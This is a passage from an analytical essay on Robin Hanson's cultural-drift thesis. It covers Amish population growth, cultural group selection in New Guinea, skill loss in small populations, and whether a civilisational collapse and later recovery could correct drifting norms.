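The model doesn't support the idea that people would return to village life, because nobody in it forgets anything. The last few people on Earth would be richer than people are today. To get from stagnation to decline, Hanson adds an argument about scale. He told Ivan that the Romans lost some techniques when production became too small to support them, and that much industrial knowledge survives only through use. A factory for advanced computer chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs customers all over the world, so a shrinking world might well lose it.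 Ordinary industry can run at a much smaller scale. The United States made most of its own steel, cars and medicines in 1950 with about 150 million people, and a billion people who stayed in contact could do far more.

Innovation may not need so many people. Only about one person in a thousand now works as a researcher, so the world's population could halve while the number of researchers doubled. Billions of people have also had little chance so far to share ideas with the rest of the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that fewer people would mean less innovation but expects other factors to matter more. Raising a country's share of researchers could delay a stall by several generations, though the share can't rise forever.

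One commenter on Overcoming Bias thinks a slow decline is the least likely outcome. The commenter argues that supply chains change constantly, so an industrial society needs many engineers just to keep going, and will either stay competent or collapse quickly. But those engineers could keep production steady without ever increasing it. There is little evidence either way, but a slow decline could include sudden failures.

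### How long the Amish would need

There are about 400,000 Amish, nearly all of them in North America. To reach eight billion, they would have to multiply by 20,000, which takes about 14.3 doublings. At twenty years per doubling, that would take about 286 years.

The doubling time has held up well so far. The Young Center, a research institute at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that there were 177,910 Amish in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, which is one doubling every 20.7 years (Amish America, *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000*). In *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, Donnermeyer (2015) complains that people often quote doubling times without showing where they come from, and that some estimates rely on the number of church districts. For the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026), researchers drew on almanacs, newsletters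 and local informants. They left out groups that drive cars, so the count covers the people relevant here, those who keep the horse-and-buggy life.

Amish population growth seems to have slowed only slightly since 2013. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth*, includes an estimate of about 280,000 Amish for 2013. Together with the Young Center's estimates, that suggests a doubling time of about 20 years before 2013 and about 22 years since. Another commenter on Hanson's blog says that growth has slowed sharply since 2012, and that on the old trend there would have been about 600,000 Amish in 2023 instead of 378,000. The 600,000 figure can't be right, because the population would have had to more than double in ten years to reach it.

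Some members leave, but the growth figures already account for this because they count only those who stay. Steven Nolt, the Young Center's director, told the American radio station WYSU (2024) that Amish families have six or seven children on average and that nearly 90 percent of the children join the church. With 6.5 children per couple, the Amish would stop growing only if about two-thirds of the children left. If half left, the population would double roughly every forty years and take nearly six centuries to reach eight billion. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that the share who stay has instead risen over the past century.

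Falling birth rates are more likely to slow the growth. The same article describes a study of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Researchers found modest signs that some couples deliberately space births from their late thirties, but no such signs among farm families without phones. Farmland is limited, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias says most Amish already work outside farming and rely on the industrial economy. Further growth would move more of them away from farm life, which goes with the largest families.

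The Haredim start with a larger population, roughly two million, so at the same rate they would need about 240 years. A commenter on Overcoming Bias says, without giving a source, that about 30 percent leave, but adds that in Israel most who leave become Modern Orthodox and still have many children.

Hanson points out that the number of Christians in the Roman Empire doubled every twenty years for three centuries. But Christianity grew largely by converting neighbours, whereas the Amish and Haredim seek few converts and rely on births.

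The change would come sooner if the rest of the world's population shrank. If that population peaks at ten billion in 2084 and then has 1.5 children per woman, while the Amish keep doubling every twenty years, the two populations would be equal in about 2260, at around 1.4 billion each. This assumes that the Amish grow at a constant rate for more than two centuries, which hardly any human group has done.

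### When AI does the research

In the Overcoming Bias post *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson forecasts that the world's economic capacity will fall with its population "unless we achieve full AGI or end aging by then". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he counts reaching human-level AI before the pause in innovation among the "off chances".

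AI systems that do research add to N in Jones's equation without anyone having more children. They have already begun doing so, for example by proving new theorems and predicting the shapes of proteins.

Research in farming and medicine may speed up less than research in mathematics, because researchers still have to wait for crops to grow and patients to recover. But the decline Hanson describes is still decades away and AI is improving quickly, so innovation now looks unlikely to stall for lack of people.

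AI would not by itself raise birth rates, so high-fertility groups could still come to outnumber everyone else. But the world would keep getting richer and more capable, so refusing new technology would be a serious handicap, and Hanson's forecast depends on that handicap being small.

### Whether slow decline would end in villages

Even without AI, a slow decline would probably not leave a world of villages. Shrinking countries tend to lose their villages first. Japan's population has been falling since about 2010, and its remote villages are emptying while people keep moving to Tokyo. A country that lost 30 percent of its people in a generation would still have a government, an army and a border.

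The groups that took over would struggle to remain villagers. A reader of *Bow To Our Future Overlords* objected that small rural communities could not support 300 million Amish in the United States, and that city life would bring them back into contact with the culture they avoid. Most Haredim already live in cities. Hanson allows that some factions may assimilate, as the Mormons did. He also said the eventual winners would develop technology, trade widely, get rich and suffer from drift too. He does expect a long period without high civilisation first, as after the fall of Rome. But medieval Europe had kings, long-distance trade and a common church, so its villages were never fully separate.

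The world would also have far fewer cultures than in Hanson's picture of 1700. If two or three insular groups grew to fill it, they would take their norms on marriage, children and authority with them. Amish congregations of a few dozen families set many of their own rules, for example about telephones, but they agree on large families and obedience to the church.

Slow decline could still correct the norm of having few children, because people who reject it would come to outnumber those who hold it. This selection between cultures does not require a return to villages. The world would reach village life only if there were a sudden breakdown during the decline. If industry failed in 2250, there might be only about three billion people, and many might already know how to farm with horses, so a larger share could carry on as farmers than could today. This is probably the most plausible route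 to a village collapse, but it still requires a catastrophe that nobody could control.

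## Whether village life would restart selection between cultures

If a breakdown left most survivors in small farming villages, then on Hanson's theory selection would begin to correct shared norms again, because the conditions it depends on would return to roughly what they were in 1700. Village poverty alone would restore some of those conditions, but not variety in norms, and harsh conditions do little to improve norms if every village has the same ones.

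### What poverty would change by itself

Selection would certainly become harsher, since villages would again have little to spare for wasteful customs.

Selection would be stronger on some customs than on others. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu societies in Africa with Austronesian ones, most of which live on islands in South-East Asia and the Pacific. In both regions, customs closely tied to the environment have changed more slowly than social and political ones. A likely reason is that a bad way of getting food causes severe harm immediately, so societies can't depart far from a good one, while a bad inheritance rule causes harm slowly. If so, village life would put stronger selection pressure on farming methods than on the shared norms Hanson worries about.

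Conditions would also change more slowly, but only after the biggest jump in living conditions that any large population has faced. People used to wages and shops would suddenly need norms for dividing land and for feeding the old from one family's harvest. In the lag model, the target would shift sharply once and then barely move. The slower change would greatly reduce misfit in the long run, because the speed of change explained most of the misfit in the earlier example.

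Cultures might eventually drift less even without selection between them, since children would learn mainly from parents and neighbours. But the first generation of parents would know little about village life, and upheaval tends to produce prophets. In Melanesia, colonial rule and then the arrival of wartime armies set off dozens of "cargo cults". Some leaders told villagers to kill their pigs and abandon their gardens because the ancestors were about to send goods.

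Some norms would change without selection. Births would probably rise within a generation, ending the low fertility that Hanson treats as the main symptom of cultural drift. But they would rise only because circumstances had changed, and they could fall again if those circumstances changed.

### Where differences between villages would come from

A collapse would create many communities, but a thousand villages founded by people from the same country would start with much the same ideas about marriage and children.

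The Price equation, a general formula for selection at several levels at once, gives a sense of how much this matters. Let F be the share of all the variation in a norm that lies between groups. F is 0 if every group contains the same mix of people, and 1 if people differ only from members of other groups. A norm that helps the group at some cost to the person who follows it can spread only if

benefit to the group / cost to the individual > (1 − F) / F.

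When F is 0.1, the benefit has to be more than 9 times the cost, and when F is 0.01, more than 99 times. If refugees sorted themselves at random into villages of a thousand people, F would be about 0.001, and the benefit would have to be about a thousand times the cost.

Real refugees would settle near relatives and people of their own faith, which would raise F. Small differences between villages could also grow. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) identify two processes that keep groups different even when people move between them: newcomers tend to copy the majority, and neighbours punish those who break local rules. Once punishment is reliable, people do better by following the norm than by breaking it, and the formula's requirement of huge benefits no longer applies. But these processes mostly preserve existing differences. In highland New Guinea, new groups formed when large, successful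 ones split. Each therefore started with a tested set of customs, while a village of refugees from many places would start with a mix.

New differences between cultures usually take a long time to appear. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* uses a family tree of the Tupi languages to estimate how often their speakers' customs changed. Shamanism, warfare and beliefs about paternity changed about once every 10,000 years. Across 48 estimates for the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European families, the median was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years. At that rate, about 29 of every 1,000 separate societies would change a given custom in a century, and about 135 would in five centuries. Most societies would still have the custom they began with, but there would be enough variation for selection to act on. Customs might change much faster just after a collapse,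 when many old ones would no longer suit the way people lived.

Past villages were also less separate than Hanson describes. Zhang and Mace (2021) report in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* that people speak about 6,000 languages today, compared with an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 before farming spread. Farmers displaced or absorbed many of the foragers they met, so village farming probably destroyed much cultural variety long before railways or state schools existed. By 1700, Islamic law, the Chinese imperial code and the Catholic ban on divorce governed family life across enormous areas, and villagers bought iron and salt from traders. In 1995, Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 customs in 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs followed ancestry especially closely. Villages descended from one modern culture might therefore stay alike in the norms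 that are supposed to diversify.

A collapse would cut political ties more thoroughly than religious ones. Christianity and Islam have outlived many of the states that spread them, and survivors would still have their scriptures.

The best argument that there would be enough variety is that the likeliest survivors, the small farmers of Africa and Asia, differ from one another far more than the world's elites do. The new world might start with hundreds or even thousands of distinct cultures, each covering many villages. But a village competes mainly with its neighbours, and their norms may often be nearly the same as its own. Ross and Atkinson (2016) point out that cultural differences can build up gradually with distance, without sharp borders between groups, and that this limits what selection between groups can do.

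### Losing clans in New Guinea

The best measurement of how fast selection between cultures works comes from New Guinea, where many small farming societies fought one another before colonial rule. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) uses ethnographers' accounts of these societies to calculate how often groups ceased to exist, and how long a custom that helped groups survive would take to spread at those rates.

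Soltis and colleagues could estimate how often groups disappeared in five populations, and the rates ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent per 25-year generation. The median was 16.7 percent, according to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, and the rate for the Mae Enga was 18 percent. The ethnographer Mervin Meggitt estimated that 35 percent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes. Allowing for the quality of the records, the long-run rate of group disappearance across the area was probably between 10 and 20 percent per generation. Zhang and Mace use 10 percent. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a beneficial custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

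A simple calculation gives about the same answer. Suppose a share e of the groups without a certain norm breaks up in each generation, groups with the norm never do, and the survivors split to fill the empty land. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. To go from 10 percent of groups to 90 percent, that ratio has to rise 81-fold, which takes

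ln 81 / −ln(1 − e) generations.

With e at 20 percent, this would take about 20 generations, or 490 years. At 10 percent, it would take about 42 generations, or 1,040 years. At the lowest rate in the New Guinea data, it would take 6,800 years.

These figures assume that the norm protects a group completely, which favors selection. If the norm only halved the risk, it would take about 1,150 years to spread at the median rate, instead of 600. A norm that began in one group in a thousand would need about 1,250 years to reach 90 percent even with complete protection.

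By comparison, selection between cultures in the present world doesn't look so slow. Under the previous section's projection, differences in birth rates would make the Amish as numerous as the rest of humanity by about 2260. Selection of the kind seen in New Guinea would take two to four times as long to spread a single norm. Several norms could spread together if the same groups held them all, but otherwise groups with different good norms would compete with one another.

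Selection could work faster for a while after a collapse, because there would be empty land. If one group grew by 2 percent a year and its neighbour by 1 percent, the first group's size relative to the second would increase about sevenfold in two centuries. This selection would mainly favour large families and healthy children, and it would end when the good land ran out.

### What happens to the losers

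When a New Guinea clan disappeared, most of its members usually survived and found refuge with relatives in other clans. Richerson and colleagues argue that selection can still work on culture, since refugees tend to adopt their hosts' customs. But they concede that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs helped the winners. The study measures how often groups disappeared, but it can't show that better norms were the reason.

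The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection explains much of cultural change. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he objects that people learn from many members of their community and from their own experience, so a custom often has no clear parent. This objection might be weaker for small isolated villages, where people would have fewer sources to learn from, but it would be stronger for a village that had just absorbed refugees from three others.

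Turchin raises a more serious problem, which is that whole cultures in New Guinea hardly ever die out, even though clans often do. The island still has more than 1,000 languages, which he takes as evidence that competition between language groups is weak. Most of the fighting is between clans that share a language and many customs, so when one breaks up, the customs it shared with its neighbours remain as common as before. Turchin concludes that selection between cultures there is very weak, despite all the killing. The 500 to 1,000 years may therefore apply only to customs that differ from clan to clan, and rules about marriage and authority could take far longer.

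He attributes the small scale of the wars to terrain. Mountains and thick forest keep groups apart and make it hard for any one group to expand far. But on the open grassland of Eurasia, speakers of Iranian languages, then Turkic and Mongolic nomads, and later Russians each spread across thousands of kilometres. Intense competition between cultures there left only a few of them.

This makes it hard for a village world to combine plenty of variety with strong selection. Simulations in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* support this, at least for traits that neither help nor harm. When local groups died out often, the whole population was less diverse, groups differed less, and culture accumulated more slowly. In *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, simulated people in isolated groups acquired more useful traits as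 selection grew harsher. When neighbouring groups could interact, the gains peaked at moderate selection and then partly reversed. That model counts individuals' traits and leaves out shared norms, but it gives reason to doubt that more hardship always improves adaptation.

Selection between cultures works much faster through copying than through groups dying out. Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, describes a model in which people imitate successful neighbours, and norms that benefit groups spread fast under plausible conditions. Good norms from different places can also combine, so a group that starts with only one can gain others. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, separates this kind of copying from conquest and faster growth, because people can copy a group without it having to outlive any other.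 But copying works best when people can see how others live, and a collapse would make that harder. The modern world already has copying, so villages would mainly add the slower process of groups dying out.

### Skills that small groups forget

Isolation can also make a society lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over the following 8,000 years or so its people lost many valuable skills. The losses probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs.

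In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of N people. Most learners end up worse than their teacher by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the teacher through luck or a useful mistake. A larger population has more learners and so more of these lucky results, and the next generation copies the best one. The average skill changes in each generation by

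β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The population at which it is exactly zero is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The threshold is about 83 people for a fairly easy skill, with α/β equal to 5, about 620 when α/β is 7, and about 4,550 when it is 9. An isolated village of a thousand could keep improving the first two skills but would gradually get worse at the third, even with everyone copying the best person available. Simulations in *Model 9*, an online tutorial on Henrich's work, show that small populations also lose traits purely by chance. For example, a village where only two people know how to make a good plough can lose the skill in one bad winter.

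N is the number of people who can learn from the same experts, so a hundred villages that visit each other count as one large population. Villages could therefore preserve skills such as blacksmithing and midwifery through regular contact, but this contact would also spread norms and reduce the differences between villages.

Laboratory experiments mostly support the link between group size and skill. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at keeping both designs and improved them more often. In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, people learned image editing from either one or five members of the previous "generation" of participants. After ten generations, the least skilled person with five teachers was better than the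 most skilled person with one. Caldwell and Millen had found no such benefit a few years earlier when people made paper aeroplanes, perhaps because people can easily work out how to make one alone.

An experiment that Derex and Boyd reported in 2016 gives Hanson more support. Groups with limited contact between their members developed better solutions than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work. The fully connected groups settled on one approach too early, while the others explored several and later combined them. This supports partial separation with some exchange, which is much less isolation than cutting villages off. The players were also solving technical problems and did not have to agree on how to live.

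The evidence from actual societies is more disputed. Vaesen (2016) and his co-authors argue that Henrich's model and similar ones produce their result only under restrictive assumptions, such as about whom people copy, and that neither archaeology nor records of recent foragers support it. Tasmanians may have sensibly given up fishing and their nets because other food gave a better return for the effort. The link between population size and tools looks stronger for farmers. In 2013, Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors, and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Kline and Boyd had found much the same for fishing tools on ten Pacific island groups. Even if Tasmania is a bad example, isolated farming villages would probably lose some of their harder skills.

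### Norms fit for a village

If selection did work, it would favour whatever helped a village through famine and war. For example, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka, another cattle-keeping people in what is now South Sudan, and absorbed many of the people they defeated. Richerson and colleagues describe research by Raymond Kelly, who traced this success to the Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Those customs helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes, which could send more men to a fight.

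This is an unusually clear case of selection between cultures, and it changed norms on marriage. But it favoured the Nuer customs because they produced bigger armies, and it did not test whether the same customs would help people run a hospital or an electricity grid.

Small-scale war can also favour loyalties that cause problems once a society industrialises. In 1968 the anthropologist Keith Otterbein compared many societies and found that those with frequent fighting between their own communities tended to organise around groups of related men. Trusting brothers and cousins above everyone else is wise in a village that expects raids, but in an industrial economy a manager who hires his cousins will often pass over people who know the job better, and an official who favours his relatives weakens the state.

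Villages would also learn caution from famine, and that caution would slow an industrial society down. A farmer with no reserves should be wary of an untried crop, since one failed harvest could kill the family. A rich society can let thousands of people try new methods and lose money, because a few large successes will pay for the failures.

The descendants of Hanson's well-adapted peasants built the modern world, and new norms replaced the old ones within a few generations of its arrival. If industry returned, people with newly selected village norms would face the same change, and there is no obvious reason they would handle it better.

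Some village norms would carry over. Any society needs its members to keep promises and look after children. A culture that valued large families for their own sake might also go on having them after farm labour stopped mattering, as the Haredim do. But many Haredi men in Israel study religious texts full time, partly funded by other people's taxes.

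## How long the cure would last

A permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe, but recovery would bring back the conditions for drift. A collapse could therefore help only if people recovered from it slowly. At the New Guinea rates, one helpful norm takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread. If the world had factories again after two centuries, it would have suffered the whole collapse but undergone very little selection.

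### Why drift would come back

Hanson expects later civilisations to decline in the same way. In *What If Culture Is Unstable?* he supposes that, rarely, a poor rural society drifts into customs that let it grow large, rich or densely settled. Selection on it then weakens, its people come to share one culture, and that culture starts to drift as fashions do. Most possible cultures work badly, so one that drifts for long enough ends in slow decline. This argument doesn't depend on modern Western beliefs, so it would apply to later civilisations too.

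The evidence for such a cycle comes almost entirely from farming empires. Rome and the Chinese dynasties rose and fell without industry, and Tainter could explain Rome's fall without mentioning drift. The only industrial civilisation so far hasn't fallen, so predicting that its successors would fall is a guess by analogy. It is much safer to predict that they would face the conditions for drift, since a society with engines and factories will also have cheap travel, large markets and people rich enough to survive bad customs.

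Some of the merging would start long before industry returned. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which Hanson co-wrote, points out that grain is easy to store and carry, so rulers can tax it and use the revenue to build states. Villagers would still have modern grain varieties, which grow in every major region. Greek city-states appeared about four centuries after the Bronze Age palaces fell, and Charlemagne ruled most of western Europe little more than three centuries after the last western Roman emperor. At that pace, kings would return before selection had finished spreading a single norm. Even if they left most village customs alone, they might impose a common religion.

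How long the cure lasted would depend on the fastest region to recover, because isolation would end everywhere once one region industrialised. Britain's industrial revolution began in the late eighteenth century, and by 1914 railways, steamships and colonial armies had reached almost every farming people.

### Whether industry would return

Farming seems easy to invent. After the last ice age, people took it up independently in at least half a dozen places, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico, while industry began only once.

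Industrialization may be more likely than its single start suggests, because by 1800 ships connected most of the world, and other countries copied British machines before they had time to invent their own. But Britain may also have been very lucky. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, printed books and water-powered textile machines some seven centuries earlier, and no industrial revolution followed. This could mean that China came close to industrializing, or that it lacked something rare.

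Historians disagree about what rare conditions might have started the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Baum and colleagues summarise three accounts. Robert Allen stresses that British wages were high while energy and capital were cheap, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to Enlightenment science and to institutions that helped entrepreneurs use it. Nicholas Crafts thinks both may have mattered. The more conditions had to coincide, the longer survivors might have to wait for another industrial revolution. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* similarly describes the coincidences that made the steam engine worth building. Early engines used so much coal that they made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing.

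One case can tell us little about how long a farming world would usually take to industrialise. The real world took about 11,000 years. Suppose the chance of industrialising is small and the same every year. If the average wait were 5,000 years, there would be an 11 percent chance of waiting at least 11,000. If the average were 100,000 years, there would be a 10 percent chance of industrialising within 11,000. These chances are too high to rule out either average.

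Published judgements also differ widely. In a tentative sketch drawn by hand, Baum and colleagues show survivors who lose industry as about equally likely to rebuild it or never to do so. They reason that Britain may have been lucky to industrialise, and that the warm periods between ice ages may leave only a few thousand years in which industry could develop. The second reason is hard to reconcile with climate models they cite elsewhere in the study, in which greenhouse gas emissions prolong the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years. In notes to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a very severe catastrophe at 95 percent or more, falling to below 90 percent if people have used up the fossil fuels that are easy to reach.

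The best reason to side with MacAskill is that survivors would know industry is possible. No Song official could have aimed to build a railway, because nobody had seen one. Japan's history shows how much faster copying is than inventing. It opened its ports in the 1850s, ran its first railway in 1872 and sank most of a Russian fleet in 1905. However, Japan could buy machines and hire foreign engineers, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

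Baum and colleagues suggest that survivors might also blame industry for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. That could delay recovery for generations, but it is very unlikely to prevent it altogether, because every group would have to keep refusing for thousands of years while any one of them could gain guns and engines by rebuilding.

Recovery therefore looks more likely than not, though nobody can say whether it would take 300 years or 3,000. The same reasons suggest it would come fairly soon, so the villages might not last long enough for selection to work.

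### Fuel, ore and scrap

A second industrial revolution would have less fossil fuel to draw on. Baum and colleagues note that people have already used the cheapest and most accessible fuels, and that a second revolution might not be affordable if Britain's depended on them. A few large opencast mines still hold coal close to the surface, so the regions with those mines would start with a big advantage.

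Charcoal can replace coal in many uses, and Brazil still smelts some of its iron with it, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that by 1850, England and Wales would have needed woodland covering about one and a half times their area to match the heat they got from coal. A charcoal economy has to grow its fuel on land that could grow food, so it would probably stay small. Baum and colleagues consider water power more promising, because it returns a lot of energy for the effort of building it and many rivers are suitable. It would drive mills and generators well, but it would not easily provide the heat for cement, bricks and steel until people had plenty of electricity.

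Expensive energy could slow economic growth enough to keep people poor even while they made technical progress. If output grew by half a percent a year and the population by one percent, the average person would get poorer. The first industrial countries escaped poverty because their output grew faster than their populations for long enough. Villagers would find that harder after several centuries of selection for large families.

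Metal is less of a worry. Miners have taken the richest ores, but most of the metal still exists, much of it in a more useful form than ore. Baum and colleagues suggest that survivors could mine ruined cities and landfills. This supply would shrink, because steel rusts and smiths lose some metal whenever they melt it. If they lost a tenth each time, about half would be gone after seven meltings. Scrap would therefore help most in the first few centuries, and villagers who waited a thousand years for selection to improve their norms would find much less of it.

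Fertiliser would be another constraint. Modern farmers depend on mined phosphate, much of which washes off fields into rivers and the sea. Bones and manure can replace it on a small farm, but they may not produce enough surplus to feed a city of factory workers.

Abandoned machines would be less useful than one might expect from their number. Hanson (2007) argues in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that societies become productive by building up different kinds of capital and carefully matching them, so a large disruption lowers output by more than the share of capital it destroys. A tractor in perfect condition is useless to someone without diesel, tyres or a supplier of spare parts.

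On balance, Baum and colleagues expect each new civilisation to be smaller than the one before, mainly because earlier ones will have depleted fossil fuels, though they say nobody can be confident about this. Accumulated knowledge and better crops might instead make later civilisations larger.

### Which knowledge would last

Survivors would inherit far more writing than people did after Rome fell. Even if most libraries burned or rotted, books in dry places could last for centuries. Some of the most valuable knowledge is also simple. Villagers can boil water, wash their hands before delivering a baby and rotate crops without any industry, and the instructions would fit on a single page.

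Hanson agreed with Ivan that cheap storage is an advantage, but it would not save techniques that need large-scale production. A village that can support a blacksmith still can't support a ball-bearing factory, and within a generation nobody would remember how to run one.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. Builders largely gave up Roman concrete for over a thousand years, even though the architect Vitruvius had described the mortar and the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had stopped making canoes, although they lived surrounded by sea.

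Hanson points out that computers could be made very durable, but manufacturers don't bother because each model is soon out of date. If innovation stopped, it would make sense to build one final generation to last for centuries and then close the factories, but by the time those computers wore out, nobody would know how to make more.

A collapse would also deprive the world of universities and laboratories. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd says that scientific progress depends less on population size than informal village innovation does, because specialised institutions now produce it. He would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. After a collapse, people would again rely on informal innovation, in communities of far fewer than 100,000 people.

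### Monasteries and hidden archives

Ivan thought a few small communities could preserve most of what matters, as monasteries did after Rome. They would need to have many children and keep their technical skills, and he thought their neighbours would protect them because they were useful. Hanson doubted this, seeing few signs today of groups that combine high technology with high fertility. He also distinguished saving old knowledge from the habit of making new discoveries.

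He compared inventors to fishers on a sea with no fish. In his view, the amount of innovation depends on how much economic activity there is compared with all the activity that came before. During a long decline that ratio is small, so even a very inventive community would achieve little. It would gain an advantage only once a new civilisation rose past the old peak, and until then it would have to keep trying to invent for centuries without benefit. Ivan accepted the distinction and then argued only that monasteries could at least save old knowledge.

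The other danger is that later rulers might destroy whatever offends them. Hanson imagined a foundation scattering small USB drives around the planet, loaded with music and the Library of Congress, along with devices to read them. The Amish or Haredim who came to dominate the world would know about the plan, warn their children about satanic objects hidden everywhere, and search for them. He thinks early Christians had less reason to hunt down Roman books, because unwanted books would vanish if nobody copied them.

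He advises hiding something useful along with the music. A working computer would let its finders do things their neighbours couldn't, so they would have a reason to protect it, and the songs would survive with it. Good paper in a dry cave would be a better choice than the drives, since flash memory can lose its contents within decades.

Censorship would probably be less of a threat after a village collapse than in the slow decline Hanson had in mind. No ruler could search the planet if messages travelled at walking pace, and a book banned in one valley might be valued in the next. Neglect would be a bigger risk. A community of a thousand farmers may contain nobody who can follow a chemistry textbook, and sooner or later somebody will burn its pages to light a fire.

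Hanson expects people to rediscover lost engineering eventually. He worries more about open inquiry, because he doubts that a new industrial society would have to develop it. He thinks spectacular progress in science and industry made abstract thinking prestigious, which led schools to teach it to everyone, and that this might not happen again. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* replies that truth-seeking is surely too useful for people to drop.

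The reply works well for questions about crops, ships and guns, because a society that gets those wrong soon suffers for it. It works less well for questions about marriage, authority or religion, because someone who doubts the accepted answers often suffers for it, while any benefit goes to other people, perhaps after the doubter's death. But a civilisation would have to ask this second kind of question to notice that its norms were drifting.

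### If civilisations keep rising and falling

A simple model shows what repeated attempts could achieve. Let e be the chance that humanity dies out before industry returns, and let f be the chance that a civilisation, once risen, fixes drift for good. A civilisation that fails falls back into villages, and the process starts again. If S is the chance of eventual success, counted from a moment when everyone lives in villages, then

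S = (1 − e) × [f + (1 − f) × S].

The first factor is the chance of reaching another rise at all. After that, the new civilisation either succeeds or puts humanity back where it started, with the same chance S as before. Solving for S gives

S = (1 − e)f / [1 − (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If e is 0.05, the chance of eventual success is about 0.79 when f is 0.2 and about 0.49 when f is 0.05. These values of e and f are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The example shows that humanity could have a decent chance overall even if each attempt would probably fail.

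The result depends heavily on e, which also covers the case where people stay in villages until a natural disaster wipes them out. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the long survival of *Homo sapiens* to argue that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. At that limit, e would be about 0.05 if the average wait for industry were 5,000 years and about 0.53 if it were 100,000 years. With e at 0.5, the two chances of success fall to about 0.17 and 0.05. The true natural risk may be much lower than this limit, but villages after a collapse might also be more fragile than humanity was in the past.

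The endless falls and rises that Hanson fears can happen only if e is zero. If e is 0.05 and no civilisation ever fixes drift, humanity rises an average of 19 more times and then dies out.

The model also gives every civilisation the same chance, which is probably too generous because each one would use up more of the fuel and ore. With f at 0.05, nearly ten civilisations would rise on average before the sequence ended in success or failure. If f started at 0.2 and halved with every new civilisation, the chance of eventual success would be about 0.32 instead of 0.79. Chances could also differ between kinds of society. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes research in which survival depends on how a civilisation governs itself, uses its resources and recovers from collapse, and some types appear doomed.

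### Trading this attempt for another

The present civilisation has already risen, so it no longer faces e, the risk of extinction before that point. If its chance of fixing drift is f, the same as any other civilisation's, then humanity's chance of eventually fixing it is f + (1 − f)S. That is 0.83 when f is 0.2 and 0.51 when f is 0.05, compared with 0.79 and 0.49 after a collapse. A collapse would replace this attempt with another that has the same chance of success, and add a risk of extinction before it began.

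So a collapse can help only if the next attempt is more likely to succeed than this one, and even then it may not. Suppose this civilisation has a 5 percent chance of fixing drift and every later one has a 20 percent chance. The chance that some civilisation eventually fixes it is about 80 percent if this one continues and 79 percent if it collapses now. Continuing is slightly better because if this civilisation fails, it will collapse anyway, and later ones can still try.

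A collapse gives a better chance of ever fixing drift only if waiting would also do some lasting harm. Suppose that every civilisation, including this one, has a further one-in-ten chance of ending for good while it is at its height. The chance that drift is ever fixed is then 0.53 if this civilisation continues and 0.57 if it collapses. If this civilisation were as capable as the later ones, continuing would again be better, at 0.60 against 0.57. These figures do not count the people who would die in the collapse.

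### Whether the next attempt would go better

A later civilisation would have a warning that this one lacked. Hanson told Ivan that the next civilisation will no doubt tell moral tales about the last one's mistakes and try to avoid them. It might deliberately keep its regions separate, or distrust young people who want to remake its customs.

Whether the tales helped would depend on which mistakes people blamed. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 causes that writers had suggested for the fall of Rome, probably the most studied collapse in history. Survivors of a modern collapse could blame machines, cities, foreigners or a lack of faith. They would have little reason to blame a slow loss of variety in shared norms, which hardly anyone worries about even now. A wrong diagnosis might make things worse, for example by persuading people that every village must obey the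 same true religion.

Slower growth is a better reason for hope. If fuel were scarce, the next industrial economy might double every hundred years instead of every twenty. In the lag model, if variety and selection were unchanged, norms would trail their target by a fifth as much as they would with the faster growth. Poorer regions might also stay separate for longer. A civilisation that got rich slowly could plausibly keep its norms in reasonable order without ever understanding why.

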